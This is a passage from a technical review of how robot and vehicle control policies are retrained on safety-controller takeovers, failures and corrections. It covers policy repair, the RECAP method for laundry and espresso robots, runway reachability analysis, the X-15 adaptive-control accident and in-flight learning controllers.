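| Original training extended by 3 million updates | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining on takeovers improved the policy far more than extending the original training with about 40 times as many updates. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the retraining samples, which lie close to the boundary where takeovers begin, whereas the original training started from random positions. The improvement wasn't steady. After 20,000 updates, the retrained policy needed fewer takeovers than the original but ran out of time more often.

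In a simulated artificial pancreas, where the safety controller can only switch off the insulin pump, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a takeover and none of the remaining 9,600 did. Tested on its own 1,000 times, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained one never did. Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the original, which left a lot of room for improvement. They also report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if the program updates the policy at every step of a takeover. All these tests took place in simulation, where the model that predicts the outcome of a rejected command can match the vehicle exactly, which is not possible with a real vehicle.

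Researchers who work with human takeovers have also used penalties. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the RLIF method gives a negative reward when a takeover begins, so it doesn't have to assume that the correction was close to optimal.

### Learning from the corrections

A penalty has to be part of a reward function, but engineers who receive a finished policy may not know the reward used to train it. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) assume that they have only the network, without its reward or training data, and they retrain the policy by imitation.

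Their safety controller takes the policy's command u₀ and looks for later commands that would keep the vehicle safe for T steps:

```
x_t+1  = f(x_t, u_t)   for t = 0 … T−1
φ(x_t) ≤ 0             for t = 1 … T
```

Here x is the state, f is a model of the vehicle, and φ is positive in unsafe states. If no safe sequence starts with the policy's command, the safety controller searches again with a free choice of u₀ and sends the result to the vehicle.

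This search is slow. In the team's driving test, it took 0.39 seconds on average, while the network took 0.0003 seconds. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. A policy that rarely needs the search would therefore be valuable even if the safety controller never failed.

The simpler of the two repair algorithms, which Zhou and colleagues call naive, runs the policy with the safety controller and records each state with the command the vehicle carried out. It then trains the policy to reproduce those commands. It repeats this process, adding new runs to the old ones, until the safety controller stops intervening. This is behaviour cloning with the dangerous commands replaced by the safety controller's, and it resembles DAgger with the safety controller as the expert.

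The drawback is that the corrections keep the vehicle safe but may be poor driving. If H is the number of steps in a run, each with a cost between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues prove that takeovers add at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

to the expected cost, where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three takeovers in a run. The last term grows with the square of the run's length. With 400 steps, even a 0.5% chance of three takeovers adds 399 to the bound, about the most that a run can cost in total. The formula explains why repeated takeovers could be expensive but gives no useful estimate of the actual loss.

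Their second algorithm looks for a safe policy that behaves as much as possible like the original:

minimise Σ |π_new(x_t) − π_old(x_t)|², subject to φ(x_t) ≤ 0 at every step

The method starts with safe runs from the naively repaired policy. An optimiser shifts the states and commands in these runs to bring the commands closer to the original policy's choices, while keeping every state safe according to the vehicle model. The policy trains on the shifted runs, and the safety controller then checks the policy in new runs. The process ends when the policy stops getting closer to the original. No vehicle drove the shifted runs, so an error in the model could make a dangerous example look safe. The new runs with the safety controller are meant to catch this.

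One test used a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but exceeded a new speed limit at the top. The naively repaired policy obeyed the limit and took 89.3 steps, while the policy from the second algorithm obeyed it and took 84.9.

The other test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The team had trained a policy to follow the middle of a lane at 8 m/s, then removed all friction from a patch of a roundabout. The car skidded out of its lane, and the policy failed to bring it back within the required five seconds.

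| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, normal road | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, slippery patch | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with safety controller, slippery patch | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair, slippery patch | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-deviation repair, slippery patch | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

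Both repaired policies returned to the lane without a takeover. The policy from the naive repair also copied the safety controller's heavy braking, while the one from the second algorithm kept most of the original speed.

Zhou and colleagues then restored the friction. The naively repaired policy turned towards the centre of the roundabout and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, on a road that the original policy had handled well. It had learned to steer inwards where the car used to skid. The state in this experiment included position, speed and heading but no measure of grip, so the policy probably could not tell before the skid whether the slippery patch was there. The policy from the second algorithm stayed in the lane. The experiment covered only one roundabout, but it clearly shows that retraining on takeovers can cause a regression, which a test on the slippery road alone would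 have missed.

### Reliance on the safety controller

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) warns that frequent intervention may make a policy too dependent on the external controller. The cart-and-pole policies that failed all 1,000 solo tests support this concern.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that training with a safety controller doesn't have to limit performance. They treat it as part of the environment and deliberately credit the proposed command with the outcome of the executed one:

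```
reward     = r(s, φ(s, a))
next state ~ P(· | s, φ(s, a))
```

Here a is the proposed command and φ(s, a) is the command that the safety controller lets through or substitutes. The same pairing produced the false record for the rover. It correctly describes the policy and the safety controller together, as long as the same safety controller is always present, but not the policy alone.

Their theorem assumes a perfect safety controller, which blocks exactly the commands after which safety can no longer be guaranteed. If so, the best policy trained and run with the controller performs as well as the best policy that never breaks a limit. In two simulated driving tasks, no violations occurred during training with a safety controller that simulated the consequences of each command, and the policies performed at least as well as those trained without one. A version that relied on a learned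 estimate of danger allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a safety controller.

The theorem doesn't require the policy to propose safe commands. If the safety controller replaces a dangerous proposal, the proposal and its replacement have the same outcome and therefore the same value, so the policy gains nothing by proposing the safe one. Oh and colleagues note that in earlier studies, policies trained without a safety controller repeatedly attempted unsafe actions, and the vehicle oscillated as control switched back and forth. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train and run with the same safety controller and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. This may be because an override usually reduces performance, in which case the policy may keep relying on overrides where they don't.

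The policy's reliance on the safety controller does little harm while the controller works, but becomes dangerous if the controller fails or engineers remove it. Changing the controller is also a problem, because the old takeovers then describe a combination of policy and controller that no longer exists. *UniIntervene++* replaces the human who decides when to intervene with an agent that learns alongside the policy. The log then needs to record the agent's version as well as the policy's, since the same proposed action might trigger a takeover under one version but not the next.

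A falling number of takeovers is weak evidence that a policy has improved. *Physical AI* similarly notes that fewer interventions by human operators are not an improvement if failures increase. A better check is to test the policy alone, as Phan and colleagues did. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) does this on an assembly task, recording the executed actions during training and disabling interventions during evaluation. For an aircraft, this test should be run in a simulator.

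If the safety controller will always be present, Oh and colleagues' method is reasonable, but adding a penalty for each override would train the policy to avoid proposing dangerous actions. If the penalty is too large, the policy will stay far from every limit and lose performance.

### Searching for failures on a runway

Takeovers reveal only the failures that a vehicle happens to approach. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched for failures in a simulator and then retrained on them. Their controller steers a Cessna 208B as it taxis at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from a camera image, and a fixed formula turns those two estimates into a steering command:

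u = tan(−0.74 · estimated distance − 0.44 · estimated heading error)

The search asks from which starting states this controller would leave the runway within ten seconds. For a state x, it calculates

V(x) = lowest value of l over the next ten seconds

where l is the distance to the runway edge and becomes negative beyond it. If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway, and x belongs to the failure region. Simulating a million runs would have taken an estimated 70 days. Instead, the team trained a network on an equation that links the values of V at neighbouring states and times, which took about 15 hours in total, mostly to render camera images and run the controller on them. They did this for five runways, at three times of day and in clear and overcast weather.

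Some failures were hard to predict. In the morning, on one runway at Grant County International Airport (KMWH), the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. The aircraft sometimes recovered from large errors in the network's estimates, while small errors sometimes led it off the runway. Engineers who chose retraining images by the size of the estimation error would therefore have chosen many of the wrong ones.

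The team took images from the failure regions at KMWH, in clear weather in the morning and at night, and labelled each with the aircraft's true position and heading. They added these images to the original training set, with extra copies to give them more influence, and continued training the existing network. The failure images were safe to learn from because they were labelled with the correct answer rather than the controller's mistaken estimate or the resulting steering command.

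Retraining shrank the failure region by 20% overall. On a runway at Atlanta (KATL) that the team used for testing, the network's estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs. Chakraborty and colleagues don't publish failure rates for each runway before and after retraining, so readers can't tell how evenly the improvement was spread. They also report that the failure region shrank from 25.75% to 14.83% of the states examined, but this came from a separate system that didn't involve the retrained network and slowed the aircraft whenever a detector recognised a dangerous image.

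Ma, Wu and colleagues also combine reachability analysis with training for vision-based controllers. They use a generative network to model the camera images and add statistical bounds to the analysis, aiming to verify the controller's safety as well as find its failures.

### Forgetting and regressions

The retrained taxiing controller failed to keep the aircraft on the runway from some starting positions and headings that the old controller had handled. This happened in the morning at KATL, 110 metres along the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues give it as an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability while it learns from new data.

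Forgetting happens because the same parameters affect the network's output for many different images. A change that corrects its estimate for one dark runway marking also shifts its estimates elsewhere. If the training data contains only failures, nothing pulls the other estimates back. Mixing in old data adds that pull:

total error = (1 − m) · average error on old images + m · average error on failure images

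The share m of failure images in the training set has to be large enough to change the network but small enough for it to keep its existing abilities. With 10,000 old images and 500 failures, m is about 5%, and the network may barely respond to the failures. If each failure appears ten times, m rises to 33%. The extra copies give the failures more weight in training but don't make them more varied, so the network may memorise those 500 images without learning to handle similar ones.

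When the old data is missing, the original policy can partly replace it. Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm pulls the new policy towards the original policy's commands. This protects the old behaviour only in states where the algorithm compares the two policies.

Neither method can fully protect abilities the network had without being trained for them. The failure images came only from KMWH. If the original training set contained no images of the KATL runway either, the old controller's success there came from generalisation, and retraining changed how the network generalised. More old data might have helped, but only by chance. Engineers can find such a regression reliably only by running both versions of the controller from the same starting states.

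The overall failure rate is a poor substitute for this comparison. Suppose that the old controller fails from 250 of 1,000 starting states and the new one from 200. Retraining may have fixed 50 failures and caused none, or fixed 90 and caused 40. Both give the same 20% improvement:

new failures = old failures − fixed + newly caused

The rover's results have the same gap. The retrained policy would have needed a takeover in 8 tests, down from 100, but Phan and colleagues don't report whether those 8 were among the original 100, so all of them could be new.

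A paired test produces a list of the failures that retraining introduced, which engineers can add to the next training set. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained their controller once and recommend searching for failures again afterwards, since a changed controller can fail in new ways. Their retrained controller still left the KATL runway where another runway joins from the right, a layout absent from the KMWH failure images.

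## Robots retrained on their own successes and failures

Engineers can keep a robot's failed attempts in the training data and train the policy with labels that mark which actions were good and which were bad. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence does this with robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The method, RECAP, retrains a vision-language-action model. This is a large neural network that takes in camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. The network's weights do not change while the robot works.

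The company first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the task at hand. Each round of the cycle has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Engineers train a value model on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The training program uses the value model to label each action as positive or negative.
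4. Engineers retrain the policy with these labels and load the new version onto the robots.

Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in every round, which the team found useful for avoiding drift. The conference version of *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a round takes an average of about 200 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor.

The training data comes from three sources. In demonstrations, a person steers the robot through the whole task by remote control. The robot's own attempts contain the mistakes the policy actually makes, along with some quicker ways of working. In corrections, an expert watches an attempt and takes over when it goes wrong, which gives the policy examples of how to recover. *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's web page on the method, notes that corrections work well for obvious mistakes but less well for finer details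 such as speed.

### Scoring actions by the time they save

The value model predicts how many steps remain before the task succeeds. It learns from a simple reward:

```
reward =  0        at the last step of a success
         −C_fail   at the last step of a failure
         −1        at every other step
```

C_fail is a large constant, so the value V of a state is roughly minus the number of steps remaining, and much lower if the attempt is likely to fail. Engineers fit V to what happened after each logged state. This avoids the overestimates that Q-learning produces when it searches through unlogged actions. But V reflects how well people and earlier policies did from that state, which may be far worse than the best possible result.

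An action's score, its advantage, is the progress over the next 50 steps minus the time spent:

advantage = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

The robots receive 50 commands a second, so 50 steps take one second. Suppose the model predicts 2,000 remaining steps when the robot grips a shirt and 1,920 a second later. The robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the shirt slips instead and the prediction rises to 2,100, the robot has lost 100 steps of progress in that second, so the advantage is −150.

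This helps engineers find mistakes that cause trouble only later. The company's example is a robot that grasps an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and then struggles to insert it. An accurate value model would give the grasp a low score, even though the failure comes during insertion.

### Asking for good actions

An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts was positive, but used about 10% for T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow. Corrections always count as positive. During training, the policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" with each example, except for a random 30% that have no label. In operation, it always receives the positive label.

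The effect of the label follows from Bayes' rule:

P(action | positive) ∝ P(action) · P(positive | action)

Suppose that a robot picks up cups by the handle in 70% of its attempts and by the rim in 30%. Half of the handle grips are positive, but only a tenth of the rim grips. Asked for a positive action, a perfectly trained policy uses the handle in 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.03) = 92% of attempts. Engineers can strengthen the effect without retraining by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without the label:

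new policy ∝ P(action) · (P(action | positive) / P(action))^β

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary labelled policy, and β = 2 raises the share of handle grips to 98%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can cause overly aggressive motions.

Labelling failed attempts instead of deleting them preserves useful information. Without them, the value model would be trained only on states that led to success, and it could not distinguish a slow attempt from a hopeless one. Failed attempts also contain good actions. In one that Amin and colleagues show, the robot opens a fridge door, then tips over the water filter it was meant to take out. In a successful laundry attempt, an arm crumples the folded shirt before the robot recovers and folds it again. A filter that keeps only successes would discard the door opening and keep the crumpling as an example to imitate.

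*Learning to Fold* (2026), an entry that won prizes in the 2026 LeHome Challenge, combined RECAP's labels with advantage-weighted regression. It explains that the positive label lets some bad actions through, like the rim grips above, and that weighting the training data removes most of them. Because the entry used both methods, its prizes are weak evidence of how much the labels contributed.

### Results on laundry, boxes and espresso

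Amin and colleagues collected the following data after the initial demonstrations:

| Task | Time limit | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of 2 rounds | None |
| Folding varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 in each of 2 rounds | 360 in each of 2 rounds |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 in 1 round | 429 in 1 round |

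They compared the final policies with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, throughput, the number of successes per hour, more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half. Throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds. Throughput on boxes dropped after the first round but doubled after the second. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, although for boxes the paper gives rates for separate stages, such as folding and labelling.

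The team also tried to remove a single fault. From one starting position, the policy often folded a T-shirt incorrectly, for example with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text of the 2025 paper describes this as learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot's own attempts contributed to the improvement.

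The developer tested its own system, used human graders to decide which attempts had succeeded, and ran each policy in the setting where the training data was collected. Its web page and paper also don't fully agree. On the web page, the company claims that the success rate for espresso more than doubled when it added data from the robot. If the final rate was above 90%, failures must have fallen by a factor of more than five, but the paper reports a factor of about two.

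Neither version of the paper compares RECAP with plain imitation of the successful attempts. The nearest comparison is with advantage-weighted regression, which gives bad actions little weight. A policy trained this way on the same data had a reasonable success rate but was much slower than RECAP's. It started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, which may explain part of the difference. The 2026 version also tests a policy trained without the robot's own attempts, which performed worse on T-shirts and shorts. This is evidence that the attempts were useful, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the failures.

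### Comparisons by other groups

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) made the missing comparison in a simulator, where a robot arm had to move a chess king from one named square to another. They started with 1,000 demonstrations and added 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeded 32% of the time. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per policy after equal amounts of training.

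| Training data | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 32.9% |
| Demonstrations and all attempts, labelled with a value model | 30.0% |
| Demonstrations and all attempts, labelled by final outcome | 29.8% |

The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so neither the failed attempts nor the labels had a measurable benefit. The policy did respond to the labels, because the version trained with outcome labels succeeded only 24% of the time when asked for negative actions.

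One likely reason for the poor result is that too many steps were labelled positive. The value model marked 72% of the steps in successful attempts as positive and 48% of those in failed ones, so the overall share was above the 40% that Amin and colleagues usually aimed for. Kripner and Straka also left out RECAP's labelled pretraining and human corrections, and they trained each policy only once. Their experiment casts doubt on whether RECAP works generally, but it doesn't refute the results on real robots.

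The value model can also memorise its training data. *SimPT* (2026) points out that RECAP scores the same episodes that it used to train the value model. *SimPT* instead divides the episodes into five groups, scores each group with a model trained on the other four, and smooths the scores over time. The revised method succeeded in 24 of 25 scenarios, against 18 for standard RECAP. The overall improvement was smaller, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Kripner and Straka tried a similar split without smoothing and reached 31.3%, which was within the margin of error.

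A policy may also ignore its label. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tested an older and simpler method on 20 simulated tasks and found that performance stayed the same regardless of the advantage requested. Engineers can check for this in a simulator by requesting negative actions, as Kripner and Straka did. If the results don't get worse, the policy is probably imitating good and bad actions alike.

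*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports better results when the policy imitates only successes, but its method uses failures to choose which parts of those successes to emphasize. When a robot fails, the training program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended. It then searches all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments and trains the policy on those moments more often.

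The new method raised the average success rate over five tasks from 81.0% to 97.3% on two robots that had supplied no training data. With a fleet of 96 robots, it raised the success rate on a phone-packing task from 79.2% to 98.3%, while the team's own version of RECAP reached 75.0%. The comparison is uneven because that version had only one round of retraining, while the new method kept collecting data and updating the policy. With only eight robots, the new method made the policy worse on two tasks, perhaps because there were too few successes to match the failures.

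Other studies support different uses of successes and failures. In *VLAW* (2026), imitating successful real attempts improved a policy over two rounds, though adding successes generated by a learned simulator improved it much more. *Failing Forward* (2026) trained a model on 50 successful or corrected runs and 50 failures, and used the failures to steer the robot away from similar actions. Steering raised the robot's success rate at picking up a cube from 50% to 92% over 50 trials. Both figures come from the same trained model, so the experiment measures the benefit of steering but does not show how a model trained without the failures would have performed.

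A robot's own attempts may contain few serious failures. *RePO-VLA* (2026) therefore deliberately caused slips and moved objects out of place, then collected corrections from those states. It compared this approach with a reproduction of RECAP on a fixed amount of data and concluded that neither method dominates.

### A successful attempt can still be unsafe

These studies measure success at the task, which is different from physical safety. A robot that folds a shirt with the collar facing down has failed without endangering anyone, and Amin and colleagues report that most failures in box assembly happened because the policy ran out of time. A robot can also succeed at a task while acting unsafely, for example by swinging its arm close to someone's face before serving a coffee correctly.

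RECAP's reward depends only on time and success. Graders account for some hazards, and fail an espresso attempt if the robot drops the portafilter or spills coffee, but a near miss doesn't change the outcome. With a fresh battery, the late-braking drone from the first section would score well under this reward, because it landed quickly and without damage.

A hypothetical robot carries coffee past a person. The long route takes 10 seconds. A shortcut close to the person's hand takes 8 seconds, which saves 100 steps, but the arm hits the hand on average once in 1,000 trips. Over 400 shortcut trips, there is a 67% chance of no collision. In that case, the value model would have no evidence of danger and would score the shortcut as good.

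Recording a collision as a failure may not be enough to discourage the shortcut. Suppose the penalty for a failure is 10,000 steps, the full time limit for the espresso task. At one collision per 1,000 trips, the risk adds an average of only 10 steps per trip, so the shortcut, which saves 100 steps, is still better by 90. The penalty would have to exceed 100,000 steps for the long route to score better.

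Repeated retraining can make the problem worse. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on 20% of its trips, every shortcut trip scores above every long trip, and the threshold is set so that the top 40% of trips count as positive. All the shortcut trips are then positive, and so are a quarter of the long trips. Half of the positive examples are shortcuts, so the next version takes the shortcut half the time. In the following round, all of the top 40% are shortcut trips, so the version after that always takes the shortcut. By then the collision rate has risen fivefold, although throughput has improved in every round.

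Deleting failures would not prevent this, because almost all the dangerous trips are successes. Engineers need a safety label that doesn't depend on the outcome. One option is to add a second condition:

positive = (advantage > threshold) and (safety cost ≤ limit)

The cost could come from measured contact force, speed near people or distance from them. Near misses are especially useful. If the arm must stay at least 10 cm from a hand and every shortcut breaks that limit, 400 trips provide 400 examples of unsafe behaviour, whereas counting only collisions might provide one or none. The policy can still produce some actions that were labelled negative, as with the rim grips, so the robot would also need a separate safety controller.

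Operator corrections need the same check, because RECAP automatically labels them positive, even if the operator hurries the arm past someone's hand. RECAP's reward also doesn't penalize takeovers, so a dangerous attempt that the operator rescues can count as a success. Similarly, a policy can wrongly get credit for what an automatic safety controller did.

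## Controllers that keep learning in flight

Most of the controllers described so far don't change until engineers retrain them on the ground. If a control surface jams or the wind exceeds anything in training, such a controller can respond only in the ways it learned before take-off. Those responses may be enough, as they were for the Abu Dhabi racing drone when the measured forces differed from its training model. If they aren't, retraining after landing is too late to help that flight.

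### The X-15 accident

Aircraft had controllers that adjusted themselves in flight long before neural networks were used to fly them. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the system in a review of that aircraft's fatal flight.

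The MH-96 automatically adjusted the gain, the number that sets how far a control surface moves for a given error. The right gain depends on dynamic pressure, which measures how hard the air pushes on the aircraft:

```
dynamic pressure q   = ½ · air density · speed²
surface deflection   = K · error
angular acceleration ≈ c · q · surface deflection
```

Here K is the gain and c is a constant for the aircraft. The strength of a correction depends on K times q, so if q falls to a tenth during a climb, K must rise tenfold to keep the same response. K must fall again in the descent. Otherwise each correction is too strong, the aircraft overshoots, and the system overcorrects in the other direction. The control surfaces have limited range and speed, so the oscillation may settle into a repeating pattern called a limit cycle.

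The MH-96 adjusted its gains by a fixed rule rather than with a trained network. This gave the pilot nearly the same response throughout aerodynamic flight, without an accurate model of the aircraft. The system switched on small thrusters where the air was too thin for control surfaces to work. It had a known tendency to go into limit cycles near its maximum gain.

On 15 November 1967, Maj. Michael Adams flew the aircraft to a peak altitude of 266,000 feet, according to NASA. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment had begun to arc, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft slowly drifted off its heading. Ground control saw signs of trouble but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and he probably misread it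 while using the thrusters.

The aircraft entered a spin. After three turns it came out in an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their stops. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations. They conclude that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took direct control of the thrusters, as the procedure required. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing experiment, which management had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. They also think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly describes a combination of electrical, instrument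 and control failures, made worse by the design of the cockpit interface.

The accident is therefore weak evidence against adaptive control in general, although *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive control system. It is stronger evidence against relying on a pilot to switch off a misbehaving system, because Adams had an extremely high workload and probably could not tell that he had a control problem.

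### An F-15 with an online neural network

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System automated that decision. It ran on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wings. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe how a neural network learned during flight to compensate for simulated damage:

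1. A reference model turned the pilot's stick and pedal movements into the rotation that a healthy aircraft should produce.
2. An approximate model of the aircraft calculated the control surface positions needed for that rotation.
3. A conventional feedback controller corrected the remaining errors.
4. The network looked for patterns in those errors and added its own correction.

The network was of a simple type called sigma-pi, which multiplies its inputs together and takes a weighted sum of the products. With pitch rate and stick position as inputs, for example, it could weight each one separately and also their product. Its output and learning rule were

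```
correction          = Wᵀ · B
rate of change of W = −G · (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)
```

where B contains the products of the inputs, W the weights, and Z a signal calculated from the tracking error. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero. Without L, a persistent error would make the weights grow for as long as it lasted. With it, a constant positive error and constant inputs would bring the weights to rest at −B/L. A larger L keeps the corrections smaller but may leave more of the error in place.

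A proof showed that the tracking error and the network's weights would stay within bounds. But a bounded error can still be large enough to damage an aircraft, and the proof did not cover computer faults. The network ran on a processor with no backup, so the team worried most about a "hardover", a rapid and sustained command in one direction.

The pilot could select a simulated failure from a cockpit panel. The flight computer could lock the left stabilator (the left half of the horizontal tail) at up to 4 degrees from its normal position, or multiply the canards' response by a factor between −0.5 and 0.8. Different settings gave the network different learning rates and weight limits.

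The first safety monitor returned the aircraft to its conventional controller whenever it left a permitted range of speeds, angles, rotation rates or accelerations. In simulation, the monitor was too slow. When the team inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, the monitor never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

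The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It placed a window around the command. The command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move while it was inside the window, but the window itself moved slowly. A command that kept moving in one direction soon reached the edge, where the limiter held it and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over. In the same simulated pitch hardover, the peak fell to about 2.3 g.

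Stopping the learning matters while the limiter is blocking the network's correction, because the error may persist for that reason alone, and a network that kept learning would build up an even larger command.

The team tested the limiter by simulating a manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They flew a condition only if every run stayed within 80% of the structure's design load or further runs with recorded pilot inputs cleared it. With the most severe simulated failures, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network almost immediately. To handle changing commands, the team kept the window tight before a failure, changed its drift rate for a three-second transition, and changed it again afterwards. But they set the drift rates separately for each type and size of failure they planned to insert, so an unexpected failure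 would have no setting of its own.

Larson and colleagues report one comparison between flight and simulation in detail. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the flight computer locked the left stabilator 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre. The team replayed the pilot's recorded inputs in the simulator, which closely reproduced the aircraft's motion and the network's commands, apart from a very small command in yaw. This match supports using the simulator to test the limiter. The comparison doesn't show how much the network helped, because it includes no flight with the same failure and the network switched off.

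### A business jet that began without a model

The NF-15B's network corrected a controller that already worked, whereas *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes one that learned in flight from scratch. Researchers from Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested it on a Cessna Citation II, a business jet certified under CS-25, the European standard for large aeroplanes. The controller followed automatically generated pitch-rate or roll-rate commands, one axis at a time, without pilot input.

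The method, incremental approximate dynamic programming, starts with a local model of how small changes affect the aircraft:

Δx(t+1) ≈ F · Δx(t) + G · Δδ(t)

Here x contains rotation rates and airflow angles, and δ contains the positions of the control surfaces. F describes how the motion continues by itself, and G describes the effect of moving a surface. The program updated its estimates of F and G 1,000 times a second, giving older measurements less weight. With the setting used for pitch, a measurement kept just over a third of its weight after a quarter of a second and less than 2% after one second, so both good and bad data soon had little effect on the estimates.

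A second calculation estimated the future penalty for tracking errors and control effort, and the controller chose the surface movement that minimized the total penalty. The calculation used a quadratic function instead of a neural network because the function needs less data and computing time.

The controller also had to keep moving the aircraft to learn about it, because measurements from perfectly steady flight contain almost no information about how the elevator affects its motion. The team therefore began each trial with 20 to 25 seconds of preset control movements and later added a small, continuous oscillation to the commands. Larger movements would give better estimates but a rougher flight.

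Getting G wrong can be disastrous. Suppose the controller simply divides the error in pitch rate by its estimate Ĝ to find the elevator movement. The next error is then

new error = (1 − G/Ĝ) · old error

A correct estimate of G removes the error in one step. If Ĝ has the right size but the wrong sign, G/Ĝ is −1 and the error doubles at every step. The actual controller was more complicated, but in two pitch trials in November 2022 it estimated the wrong sign and initially moved the aircraft in the wrong direction. Konatala and colleagues suspected that sensor noise and delays caused the wrong estimates.

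In those trials, the program learned the model first, froze it, and then trained the controller on it, so the sign error remained. Five of the ten trials with this sequential method met the team's specification. The team then let the model and controller keep learning together, and all 11 remaining trials in August 2023 succeeded. Continuous learning probably helped because later measurements could correct an early mistake. But the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the sequential trials came first and the team also changed the test signals and timing between the two sets.

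*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports 15 more trials from December 2023, of which 13 succeeded. In some, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps while the controller was learning. The controller continued to follow roll commands when the flaps moved to 15 degrees and back. The two trials in which the flaps went on to 40 degrees both failed. The controller had earlier worked with the flaps at 40 degrees, with some oscillation, when the pilots set them before the controller started.

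The flights didn't include an engine failure or a jammed control surface, and the team had not yet assessed how well the controller rejects turbulence. The flights show that online learning can control a large aircraft in calm, limited conditions, but they are far from showing that it can save a damaged one. The initial learning period would be especially dangerous in an emergency. In two early roll trials, the aircraft drifted away from level flight before the controller was ready.

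The phrase "without prior knowledge" also needs qualifying. The team reset the model and controller after each trial, so neither kept anything from earlier flights. But engineers had already tuned settings such as the rate of forgetting on a detailed simulator of the same aircraft. They searched for the combination of errors in the simulated aircraft that made the controller perform worst, then tuned the settings for that case. They couldn't test beforehand the exact controller that would emerge in flight, so they tested the learning procedure. During the flights, an engineer used a laptop to compare the model's predictions with the measured motion and could intervene if they diverged.

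### Retraining a drone's policy every five seconds

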